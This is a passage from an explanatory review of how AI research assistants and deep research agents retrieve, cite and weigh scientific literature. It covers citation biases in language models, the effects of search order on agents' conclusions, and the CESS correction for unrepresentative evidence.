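Without a licence or login, current research assistants such as Elicit, OpenScholar and Asta (from the research institute Ai2) may have only the title and abstract of a paywalled article. Acharya and colleagues gave full-text indexing as one reason why researchers now find work in lesser-known journals. If the index contains just the abstract, a relevant result that appears only in the body of the article can be as hard to find as it was before full-text search.

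Closed articles are also at a disadvantage in retrieval, because a system that retrieves chunks favours longer texts. An open paper might provide 40 chunks, while a closed paper of the same length provides only one, the abstract. An abstract summarises the whole paper, so it should match a broad question better than a typical chunk does, but it will do worse on a narrow question about methods or side effects.

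Most forum posts, preprints and company reports on AI alignment are free to read in full, but some relevant work in medicine, psychology and law is in journals that charge for access. An assistant could therefore describe a forum post's argument in detail but summarize a clinical trial of a chatbot from its abstract alone, even if it ranked the trial first.

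## Which papers language models choose to cite

Search engines influence what researchers read, but people used to decide what to cite. When an AI research assistant writes a review, a language model chooses the citations, or at least proposes them. Researchers have studied these choices by asking models either to name relevant papers from memory or to choose from a fixed set.

### References from memory

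*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers that appeared online after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised their reference lists. GPT-4 received each paper's abstract and introduction, with the citations anonymised, and had to suggest a reference for each citation. About 64 percent of the suggestions were real papers, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same tendency.

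Part of this gap could arise because the researchers had to leave out invented references, which have no citation counts. A model is more likely to get a title right if the paper is famous, so this could have removed more obscure papers than famous ones. If GPT-4 garbled the title of an obscure paper, for example, that suggestion dropped out of the comparison. This probably happened, because where GPT-4 invented a reference, the paper actually cited there tended to have few citations.

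Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, allowed for this problem in a much larger study. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper really had, 274,951 in total. About 43 percent of the suggested references existed. For each paper, the researchers compared these with an equal number of the paper's own most cited references. The suggestions still had more citations, so faulty recall can't explain the whole gap.

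The table compares the suggestions that existed with the authors' own references:

| | GPT-4, 166 machine-learning papers | GPT-4o, 10,000 papers in many fields |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Median 1,326 higher | About 90% in the top tenth of their field and year, over 60% in the top hundredth |
| Age | Somewhat older | Same median year, but fewer from before 2000 and fewer from the latest years |
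| Venues | Much the same; where they differed, more often NeurIPS (a leading conference) or arXiv | *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* enter the ten most common journals; *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters* drop out |
| Titles and authors | Shorter titles, fewer authors | Shorter titles, fewer authors |

Researchers also favour famous papers, so GPT-4o's suggestions are better compared with researchers' reference lists than with the literature as a whole. GPT-4o showed the same preference more strongly. The suggested papers that existed were among the most-cited 1% more than twice as often as the researchers' references were.

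The GPT-4 suggestions were older than the authors' references, while the GPT-4o suggestions had the same median publication year. Machine learning moves quickly and its authors cite a lot of very recent work, which could explain the difference. The references that GPT-4o invented were newer than the real ones, so including them in the analysis would falsely suggest that the model prefers recent research.

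GPT-4o's suggestions fitted the topic of each paper about as well as the authors' own references did, as measured by embeddings, so it wasn't just listing famous papers. Only 9 percent of its real suggestions were in that paper's reference list, so it wasn't simply copying the list from memory either. It suggested the authors' earlier work less often than they cited it themselves, which may be an improvement. But 29 percent of its real suggestions overlapped between different papers, a sign that it kept returning to the same works.

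Algaba and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 cites famous papers disproportionately because its training data mention them more often. This explanation fits the finding that GPT-4 tended to invent references when the correct one was obscure. If so, past citations would affect a model's suggestions even when nobody asks for popular work.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields. The median citation count of the references that existed ranged from 359 to 1,133, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that models favor highly cited work, because the prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work. The study also used agreement between models to detect invented references. When at least three models named the same work, it existed 95.6 percent of the time. Requiring such agreement is a good way to remove invented references, but it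 would also remove real papers that only one or two models name, which are probably less famous.

### Whether the lists look human

An auditor could detect a model's reference lists without reading the papers if the lists had an unnatural structure. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using the same 10,000 papers. For each paper, they drew one network from its own reference list, one from the real papers GPT-4o suggested, and one from random papers in the same field. Each network linked the paper to its references and linked any references that cited each other. They then trained classifiers to tell the three kinds of network apart.

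| Information given to the classifier | Authors or random papers | Authors or GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the network | 90% correct | 61% correct |
| Embeddings of the titles | 91% correct | 83% correct |

A classifier that used only the network's structure could easily spot the random lists but could hardly distinguish GPT-4o's lists from the authors'. A more powerful classifier that combined embeddings with the network told them apart with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o's lists therefore differ from the authors' mostly in which papers they include and very little in how those papers connect.

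Mobini and colleagues don't know which differences the classifiers detected. One could be title length, since the embeddings came from titles and GPT-4o's were shorter. Different companies' models seem to share some of these differences. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's lists could still distinguish lists by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the authors' lists 72 percent of the time.

### Fewer critical citations

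A model can also change what a citation is for. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote replacement sentences and chose the works to cite. Another model then classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

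Contrasting citations made up 19 percent of citations in the authors' sentences and 11 to 17 percent in the models'. When an author had written a contrasting sentence, the models wrote a supporting one 12 to 31 percent of the time. They made the opposite change much less often. The models also chose works with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the works the authors chose, and their preference for highly cited works was strongest when they were supporting a claim.

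The models saw only the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side of the gap, while an author knows which earlier results conflict with the new ones. The models were therefore likely to cite less critically. But when Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, the tone of its citations barely changed, so better retrieval may not solve the problem.

Favouring well-cited papers and softening criticism would both make contrary results even harder to find in a dispute like the one over beta-amyloid in muscle disease.

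Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 percent of cases, while every model made such citations in less than 2 percent.

### A choice among thirty papers

These studies can't fully separate a model's preferences from its knowledge, because a model working from memory can't suggest a paper it doesn't remember. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the models the papers directly.

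The researchers' candidate pool was a fixed set of 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations when it was collected, which excluded both obscure papers and the most famous ones. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts, hid the venues and citation counts, and gave each paper an invented author and a random year. Author names can affect a model's choices, and *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports gender bias in the references that models select.

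Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each received the same 120 requests, half for a short review and half for a position piece. Each request came with a panel of 30 of the 120 papers, chosen at random, and the model could cite at most ten of them. Each paper appeared in about 30 panels, and no search engine influenced which papers the models saw.

### What random choice would produce

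Even a model with no preferences would cite some papers more than others by chance. To measure this, the researchers simulated a null baseline 150 times, keeping each panel and the number of papers the model had cited from it but picking the papers at random.

Each model made about 1,200 citations. If these were spread evenly, the twelve most cited papers, a tenth of the pool, would get 10 percent. Under random choice, the top twelve got 15.6 percent, or about 190 citations. Each model's own top twelve got between 23.3 and 30.2 percent, or roughly 280 to 360 citations.

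The uncited papers are even stronger evidence. If a model picks ten papers out of thirty at random, each paper has a one in three chance of being among them. The chance that it misses out in all of thirty showings is

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{30}\approx 0.000005$$

or about 5 in a million. Some papers came up fewer than thirty times, which raises the average chance to about 3 in 100,000. Even then, a model choosing at random would leave any of the 120 papers uncited in only about one run in 300. Every real model left at least two.

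| Model | Citations to its top twelve papers | Papers it never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
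| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

More capable models tended to concentrate their citations more, though not consistently. GPT-5 mini gave its top twelve a slightly larger share than the full GPT-5 did.

These figures show that the models have stable preferences, but not that the preferences are bad. A good reviewer wouldn't choose at random either.

### Why a second model adds little

The models' citation choices were largely similar. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than it would have by choosing at random. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. Correlations were almost as high between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

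The models also agree on individual papers. All eleven skipped 19 percent of the papers in a panel, compared with the roughly 1 percent they would all have skipped if each had picked a third of the papers independently. All eleven chose the same paper 2.5 percent of the time, which should almost never happen by chance.

This limits what someone can gain by using several models. The researchers measured concentration by the overlap between reference lists. Two random lists of ten from a pool of 120 share 0.83 papers on average, and two lists from the same model shared about 0.5 more than that. Suppose a user mixes *L* models in equal parts, and that any two have preferences of equal strength with correlation *r*. Two lists then come from the same model with probability 1/*L* and have the full excess overlap. Otherwise they have only a fraction *r* of it. The share of the excess that remains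 is

$$\frac{1}{L}+\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)r$$

With eleven unrelated models, *r* would be 0 and only 9 percent would remain. With *r* between 0.65 and 0.71, 68 to 74 percent remains, and the measured figure was 72 percent.

The best mixture of models found in a search still left 55 percent of the excess, and it used only the three models with the weakest preferences. The best single model left 60 percent, so most of the improvement came from choosing a less selective model and little from combining several.

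A second company's model may catch factual mistakes in a reference list, but its agreement isn't independent confirmation, because it is likely to leave out many of the same papers as the first.

### What the favoured papers have in common

The preference depends mainly on what the abstracts are about. The researchers had eleven models rewrite every title and abstract, then gave the new versions to GPT-5 mini. Four of the rewrites kept the meaning but almost none of the wording, and GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed. In another test, they moved each title and abstract to a different record but kept the record's invented name, year and position in the panel the same, and the preference moved with the text.

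The text accounts for an estimated 89 percent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. The invented names and random years account for about 5 percent, mostly because of the names, even though a made-up surname gives no information about a paper. The rest comes from chance features of the experiment, such as the order of the papers.

The models favoured papers about knowledge distillation itself over papers that applied it. For example, they preferred "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" to a paper on 3D object detection. The researchers scored each paper by counting words such as "teacher", "student" and "distill" and subtracting the count of words such as "speech", "medical" and "video". This crude score explained 29 percent of the variation in the preferences the models shared.

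Relevance may explain much of this preference. Every request gave the topic as "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", and a paper mainly about distillation fits that topic better than one that uses it to detect objects. A reviewer limited to ten citations could reasonably leave out the second paper. Alemohammad and colleagues reject this explanation because human experts given the same topic and papers didn't show the same preference.

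### Eight experts on the same task

Eight researchers who knew the knowledge-distillation literature completed 53 of the 120 requests, using the same panels and limit of ten. On those requests, the twelve papers they cited most received 18.9 percent of their citations, close to the 18.7 percent expected by chance. (This baseline is higher than the one for all 120 requests because luck matters more with fewer requests.) For the models, the share ranged from 24.5 to 31.9 percent. The experts left two papers uncited, about what chance would produce, while the models left between 8 and 26.

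The experts only had to select papers, whereas the models also wrote the text. The researchers therefore had the models repeat the 53 requests, only listing the papers they would cite. The models still concentrated their citations, and most left even more papers uncited, so the difference in tasks doesn't explain the result.

A more serious weakness is that one expert completed 41 of the 53 requests, so the comparison is mostly between eleven models and one person. The other seven experts completed too few requests to show much on their own.

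The experts' choices were also inconsistent. When the researchers split the requests into two halves, the papers the experts favoured in one half were no more likely than others to be favoured in the other. The main expert may have considered nearly all the papers suitable for such a broad topic, or may have chosen quickly. Either way, these choices are a poor standard of relevance. They show that someone who knows the field can do the task without sharing the models' preferences, but not that those preferences are wrong.

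A better comparison would have perhaps twenty experts each complete the same few dozen requests and explain what they left out. If the experts' choices were similar to each other but different from the models' choices, that would be good evidence that the models omit relevant work.

### When the papers come from models

The researchers also tested what happens as model-written papers enter the literature. After each round of 120 requests, they added the model's 120 new papers to the pool, then drew new panels from it. They ran this test with four OpenAI models and four Google models. They had to exclude the Claude models because those models kept citing more than ten papers.

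By the last of the twelve rounds, the pool held 1,440 papers and a typical panel contained only two or three of the original ones. When an original paper appeared in a panel, the models cited it 33 percent of the time in the first round and 63 percent of the time, on average, in the last. The model with the strongest preference reached 92 percent in the last round. The original papers still received only 16 percent of all citations, because so few remained in each panel. Random choice would have given them about 8 percent.

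Less competition explains some of the rise. An original paper has few strong competitors in a panel of mostly model-written papers, while in a panel of thirty originals it competes with 29 others that the model may be just as likely to choose. To test this, the researchers compared panels within the same round that happened to contain different numbers of originals. Each additional original lowered the other originals' chances of being chosen, by as much as 3 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the models showed no clear effect.

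A preference for the original papers may be good, since they report real research and the new ones are short pieces written from abstracts. The experiment also provides little evidence about the Matthew effect, because the panels were random throughout, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again.

Citations became more concentrated over the rounds, mostly because the pool of papers grew. In the last round, the top tenth of papers received 31 to 40 percent of citations, but random choice from a pool that size would have given them 29 percent.

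### Learned popularity or a shared sense of quality

Besides relevance, there are two main explanations for the models' shared preferences. One is that models learn from their training data which papers are popular and recognise those papers from their abstracts. The other is that models have similar ideas of what a good paper looks like. Preferences based on popularity would carry past citation habits into new reviews, while a sense of quality could help readers if it is accurate.

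The rewritten abstracts make it unlikely that models simply match remembered wording. Popularity could still explain their choices, because a model could recognise a well-known idea in any wording.

The model-written papers are better evidence because they have no citation history. Every model still concentrated its citations on some of them, by 2 to 11 percentage points more than chance. Learned popularity can't fully explain this, though a model could still favour a new paper because it resembles a popular one.

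The models' preferences correlated at 0.68 for the original papers but only 0.20 for the model-written ones, which seems to be evidence against a shared sense of quality. However, each pool grew by 120 papers a round, which is the output of one model, so each model was probably choosing among its own papers. If so, low agreement would be unsurprising, because the models weren't judging the same texts.

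Alemohammad and colleagues leave the question open, and the evidence so far fits a mixture of explanations. Popularity clearly matters when models name papers from memory, but relevance and a shared style of judgment may matter more when they can read the abstracts.

A cleaner test would use real papers published after the models' training data ended, and every model would choose from the same panels. Experts would score the papers' methods without seeing the models' choices. If the models stopped agreeing, their agreement on older papers probably came from learned popularity. If they still agreed and chose the papers with high scores, a sense of quality would be the more likely cause. If they agreed on papers with ordinary scores, they would share a bias that has little to do with popularity or quality.

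### What happens without the limit of ten

The models showed these preferences only when they had to leave out most papers. In a pilot without a citation limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers in each panel, and Alemohammad and colleagues couldn't distinguish the models' choices from random ones.

The preferences may still have been there, because they are harder to detect when a model cites nearly everything. If it cites 25 of the 30 papers it is shown, a paper it never skips gets only 1.2 times as many citations as the average paper. Still, the pilot suggests an easy remedy, which is to let the assistant list all the relevant papers it found, perhaps in an appendix to a short review, so that it has less need to drop any. The user then has to decide which ones to read, and may well start with the most cited.

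The researchers didn't test limits between 10 and 22, so it isn't clear how tight a limit has to be before the same papers start being left out. Most written reviews do have a length limit.

The tests also covered only one topic, using short requests and moderately cited papers. A general review of knowledge distillation usually suffers little from leaving out a paper that applies the technique. But in a disputed field, a paper that looks marginal may contain the main evidence against a popular claim. A useful next experiment would put a few such papers in the pool and count how often the models leave them out.

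## How search order changes what a deep research agent concludes

In the knowledge-distillation experiment, every model received all its candidate papers at once. A deep research agent reads a few documents at a time, and the first ones can affect what it searches for next, which results it opens and when it stops. Its conclusion can therefore misrepresent the available evidence even if every citation is correct.

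Suppose ten equally good studies test whether a training method reduces sycophancy. Six support the method and four count against it. With a score of +1 for each supporting study and −1 for each opposing one, the average is

$$\frac{6\times(+1)+4\times(-1)}{10}=0.2$$

so the evidence leans slightly in favour. An agent that reads only the first four studies gets an average of +1 if the supporting ones come first and −1 if the opposing ones do. It could cite all four accurately in either case, and the two reports would reach opposite conclusions.

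Four studies drawn at random would rarely mislead the agent this badly, since all four would support the method in 7 percent of draws and oppose it in 0.5 percent. But an agent doesn't search at random, and if it words each query to resemble the last study it read, the next result will probably agree with that study. If the chance of agreement is 80 percent each time, the next three studies would all agree with the first in about half of searches (0.8³ = 51 percent).

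### How early findings steer a search

*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in the search records of deep research agents. An agent with several plausible directions would follow one before it had enough evidence to compare them, and its later searches tended to reinforce that choice. In successful searches, the agent more often identified concrete candidates to check and changed direction when the current one looked weak.

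Their remedy, HypoSearch, has the agent propose several hypotheses, investigate each separately within a limited budget, and compare the results before choosing. On one benchmark, this raised the score of the model Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7 to 60.0 and used fewer tool calls than five independent searches.

*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bad start to a search causes a bad answer by planting evidence at the beginning of searches by Open Deep Research, a public agent, running on GPT-4o. Search records alone can't show this, because a hard question could cause both the bad start and the bad answer. When the planted evidence contradicted the claim under study, the agent adopted the planted position without independent support from the web in 62 percent of runs. It also recovered fewer of the findings that a good report should contain.

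In another test, Abaskohi and colleagues ranked five competing hypotheses by plausibility and had the agent start from one of them. When it started from the most plausible, later evidence overturned 24 percent of the conclusions it had accepted, compared with 46 percent when it started from the least plausible. They reduced this to 20 percent with software that blocks risky conclusions. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the software also withdraws the plans and draft text that depend on it.

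Models newer than GPT-4o are also sensitive to order. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small collections of fictional documents, so that no model could know the answers in advance. One question was who directed the invented Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always had one document that named the right person, one that named the wrong person and one that named neither. Moving the document with the wrong name from second place to first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to measure the effect. When the models received all the relevant documents in full without having to search, order had a detectable effect on only one of them.

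Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions differ in more than searching. The agents could make only three tool calls, so an agent that searched once and opened two documents had seen at most one document for each name. The whole Stellenbrook collection had three documents for the right name and two for the wrong one, but only a model with all five could see that majority. When the evidence is tied, the best answer may be that it is inconclusive. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89 percent of runs, but Claude Opus 5 did so in only 3 percent.

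The models also went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong answer 43 percent of the time. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of runs even after opening the right document, so getting it to read more would not be enough.

A record of failed searches can also keep an agent on an unproductive line of search. Xiao and Yu gave models a history of either ten failed searches or ten equally long searches on neutral material. Qwen3-Next later found a productive line of search in 87 percent of runs after the neutral history, but in only 23.5 percent after the failed searches. Seven other models showed smaller drops, between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. Whether the history described the work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable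 difference.

A user's guess can have a similar effect. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, mainly because its searches found opposing documents much less often. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss. The search tool may explain part of Luna's drop, because it matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name would favour documents that also contained it.

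*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. Luna's errors came mostly from selection, and MiniMax's largely from interpretation. This difference may explain why telling models to search for evidence against their leading answer didn't help all of them. When Xiao and Yu gave this instruction, accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 points for GLM-5, but MiniMax became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened more opposing documents.

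Agents also stop searching for poor reasons, and the order of results matters more when an agent stops after only a few. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), telling the small model Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence made it stop earlier, regardless of how useful its findings had been.

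### Why correct citations don't settle the matter

The usual check on a research report is whether each cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Many systems still do badly on this. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three leading open-source systems and found mistakes in 17, 31 and 93 percent of the sentences they sampled from the component that assembles the final report. The mistakes included missing citations as well as unsupported claims. The system with the 93 percent error rate ran on a much smaller model than the others.

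A report can pass this check and still be wrong about the subject. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a claim's source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They had PhD-level specialists check claims from deep research reports against the wider literature. One report said that some researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts. The paper it cited did say this about an earlier study, but that study had used existing language models as judges and had trained no such model. The report repeated its source's error, which was similar to the citation diversions that Greenberg found in the myositis literature.

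Another report, on scheduling construction projects, called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for changing and uncertain conditions. The specialist judged this inconclusive, because recent reviews still described other methods as state of the art and few studies had compared them directly. The sentence also had no citation to check. An assistant that answers "Which approach to reducing sycophancy is most promising?" could easily make the same mistake.

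Excluding claims in which Huang and colleagues had deliberately inserted errors, 27 percent of the claims in the test set of 15 reports were unsupported. The rate for a typical sentence is probably lower, because they selected claims that were important and likely to be wrong. The 27 percent also includes claims with invented sources or misread numbers, so it doesn't show how often accurately cited claims conflict with the wider evidence.

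Readers don't reliably notice such conflicts. Working alone on reports in their own fields, the specialists got only 60.8 percent of a set of hidden test claims right. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI agents, they got 90.9 percent right.

### Estimating what the whole pool supports

Checking claims one at a time also doesn't show whether the documents an agent read were typical of those it could have read. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, propose a way to measure this. They first fix a candidate pool of *N* documents and give each one a score *Y* between −1 and 1 for how strongly it opposes or supports a claim. The candidate-pool target is the average score:

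$$\theta^*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i$$

In the example with ten studies, it is 0.2. The average over only the documents the agent read, which Xiao and colleagues call the Opened Mean, is +1 or −1 depending on the order.

Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), tries to recover the target from a single search. It starts from this estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{raw}}=\bar m+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_{J_t}-m(X_{J_t})}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

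- Before the search, a separate model predicts each document's score from its known features *X*. The average of these predictions over the whole pool is *m̄*, so it also covers documents that the agent never opens.
- *J<sub>t</sub>* is the document that the agent reads in round *t*, and *Y* − *m* is how far the prediction for it was wrong.
- *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the agent would choose that document in that round. If it chose at random, *p<sub>t</sub>* would be 1/*N* and *N p<sub>t</sub>* would be 1. A document that the search favours has a higher *p<sub>t</sub>* and so counts for less.
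- *s<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the search would last until round *t*. Dividing by it gives more weight to late rounds, which make up for the searches that stopped early.
- *T* is the number of rounds that took place and *K* is the maximum. Dividing by *K* averages the corrections over all the rounds that could have taken place.

A one-round search of the ten studies shows how the weights work. Suppose the model predicts 0 for every study, and the ranking gives each supporting study a 15 percent chance of being read and each opposing study a 2.5 percent chance. The agent then reads a supporting study 90 percent of the time, and the Opened Mean is 0.8 on average. In the formula, a supporting study contributes 1/(10 × 0.15) = 0.67 and an opposing one contributes −1/(10 × 0.025) = −4. The average over many searches is

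$$0.9\times0.67-0.1\times4=0.2$$

which is the right answer.

No single search gives 0.2, however. Each gives either 0.67 or −4, and −4 isn't even a possible score. CESS therefore keeps only a fraction λ of the correction and limits the result to the range from −1 to 1:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{CESS}}=\text{clip}\left[\bar m+\lambda(\hat\theta_{\text{raw}}-\bar m)\right]$$

This makes the estimate steadier, but it is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. In the main medical test, λ was about 0.55, so the estimate depended on both the predictions and what the agent read.

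Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate is right on average, even if the predictions are poor, as long as the system records the true probabilities and every document in the pool has some chance of being read in every round. An ordinary search tool that always returns the same top results fails the second condition. Users of commercial assistants usually can't see the probabilities either, so the method is mainly for developers.

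### Tests on medical reviews and a public agent

The main test used 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. The models Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B each searched for four rounds with the studies in their original order, with supporting studies first, and with opposing studies first. A study scored above zero if it reported an increase in the outcome and below zero if it reported a decrease.

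The other main test used Open Deep Research on 36 non-medical debate topics. Xiao and colleagues did not change the agent's planning or writing, but replaced its search tool with one that searched a fixed pool and recorded the probabilities. The results below are for the first two documents chosen. Error is the estimate's average distance from the candidate-pool target, and sensitivity is its average change when the order is reversed.

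| Estimate | Medical error | Medical sensitivity | Public-agent error | Public-agent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical questions, CESS reduced error by 9.2 percent and sensitivity to order by 39.4 percent, compared with the average of the documents read. With the public agent, it reduced error by 60.1 percent and sensitivity to order by 87.2 percent.

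The large improvement with the public agent is little evidence for the correction itself, because the predictions alone, which don't use anything the agent read, achieved 97 percent of the reduction in error. Two documents are a small sample, so almost any reasonable estimate for the whole pool would be more accurate. The medical result is smaller but more impressive, because CESS was more accurate than both the predictions and the average of the documents read.

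Simpler methods sometimes did better than CESS. In a ten-round test on the same debate topics, Xiao and colleagues took the average of the documents read and moved it three-quarters of the way towards a fixed value learned from other questions. This method had an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS, though it was more sensitive to order. CESS also got the direction of the evidence wrong in 52 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for the uncorrected average.

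At equal accuracy, CESS was less sensitive to order than simple shrinkage in 10 of 28 settings, with no detectable difference in the other 18. This is reasonable evidence that the correction reduces dependence on order, but much weaker evidence that it gives the most accurate estimate.

The public-agent test also shows how far the order of results can change a search. The two runs in each pair started with the same question, first query and random draws, and differed only in whether supporting or opposing documents ranked first. By the fourth round, the runs had different queries in 64 percent of pairs and had read different sequences of documents in 75 percent. Each run kept its ranking throughout, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the first document.

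### Why a corrected estimate can't measure the effect of the search

It is tempting to measure the influence of search order by correcting two searches and comparing the results. Xiao and colleagues prove that this can't work. Let *g* and *g′* be two ways of searching the same pool. If a method recovers the pool's average under both, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta(g)-\hat\theta(g')]=\theta^*-\theta^*=0$$

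In the original example, the order of the studies changes the agent's finding from −1 to +1, a difference of 2. A perfect correction turns both findings into 0.2, so the difference disappears, even though the agent read completely different evidence in each case and would have written opposite reports. The better the correction works, the less the corrected estimates show about how search order affected the agent.

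Measuring that effect requires paired experiments that change one decision while keeping the question and document pool the same. Xiao and colleagues compared letting the agent choose documents with choosing them at random, and letting it decide when to stop with stopping after ten rounds. They ran all four combinations three times on each medical question with both models, for a total of 4,800 searches, and compared the uncorrected averages.

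All four combinations are necessary because the two decisions can interact. Suppose the average is 0.2 when documents are chosen at random, whether or not the agent can stop early. It rises to 0.5 when the agent chooses the documents over ten rounds, and to 0.7 when it can also stop early. Early stopping then adds 0.2, but only when the agent also chooses the documents, perhaps because it stops once its results agree.

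The effect of the agent's choices was fairly consistent across the three repetitions, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The correlation for the effect of stopping was about 0.10. Stopping may have had little effect, or its effect may have varied by chance between runs. Either way, one pair of searches would be weak evidence about the effect of stopping.

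The difference between two CESS estimates was a poor substitute for the direct measurement of the agent's choices, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models. According to the theorem, a perfect correction would leave no systematic difference, but CESS uses only part of the correction, so the search can still have some influence.

### Documents the agent can't reach

No weighting can recover the score of a document that has no chance of being read. In that case Xiao and colleagues give a range for the full average. If a share ρ of the pool is unreachable and the reachable documents average θ₊, then

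$$(1-\rho)\theta_+-\rho\;\le\;\theta^*\;\le\;(1-\rho)\theta_++\rho$$

The lower end is the average if every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper end is the average if every one scores +1. If 30 percent are unreachable and the rest average 0.5, the full average lies between 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05 and 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The evidence is on balance in favour even in the worst case, though perhaps only barely. If a third were unreachable, the lower end would be exactly 0.

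The range soon becomes too wide to be useful. Without a library login, Claude Code found only 15 of the 102 articles on the Spanish plume. If all 15 had supported the same answer to some question and the other 87 had been unreachable, the average for the full set could still be anywhere from −0.71 to 1. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, a search with no randomness could reach only 3.6 percent of the documents. Their ranges contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but covered nearly every possible value.

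The formula also assumes that the average of the reachable documents is known, but an agent that has read only some of them has to estimate it. If nobody knows how many documents are unreachable, an auditor can try several values of ρ and see which ones change the conclusion. Abstracts can narrow the range, because they often show which side a closed-access article supports.

### When the pool itself is skewed

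Xiao and colleagues say that their target describes only the chosen pool, not the whole web or what is true. An agent can represent its pool perfectly and still give a misleading answer if the pool is lopsided.

In the myositis literature, the average depends heavily on the choice of pool. It would be 0.91 if each citation that Greenberg classified counted as a piece of evidence, but −0.2 if the pool contained only the ten papers whose data he compared, four supporting and six contrary. An auditor could use CESS to estimate either average, but would need another basis for choosing the pool.

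Equal weights cause a similar problem, because a study that appears in two versions would count twice and a short forum post would count as much as a large trial. Xiao and colleagues allow for weights based on quality or shared sources, but somebody has to choose the weights before seeing the result. In medicine, the systematic reviews had already selected the studies, but a pool for an alignment question might come from the Alignment Research Dataset, whose first version had far more forum posts than arXiv papers. Reordering the documents wouldn't reveal that imbalance, so an auditor would also have to change the corpus.

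Many research questions don't have two sides. For example, answers to "Which approach to reducing sycophancy is most promising?" have no natural score from −1 to 1. An auditor could replace the question with narrower claims, such as that one method works better than another on the same benchmark, and score the evidence for each. This would reveal a one-sided search on the methods those claims cover, but the claims would probably leave out any method missing from the pool.

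## How conflicting and repeated sources affect an assistant's confidence

Suppose an assistant starts with even odds on whether a training method reduces sycophancy. It then finds an experiment whose result is three times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. This raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent confidence. But suppose it finds five forum posts about that experiment and counts each one as a separate experiment. It then triples the odds five times:

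$$\frac{3^5}{3^5+1}=\frac{243}{244}\approx 99.6\%$$

Nobody has run a second experiment, so the right answer is still 75 percent. Reviews that amplify a claim and one-sided searches both make this mistake more likely.

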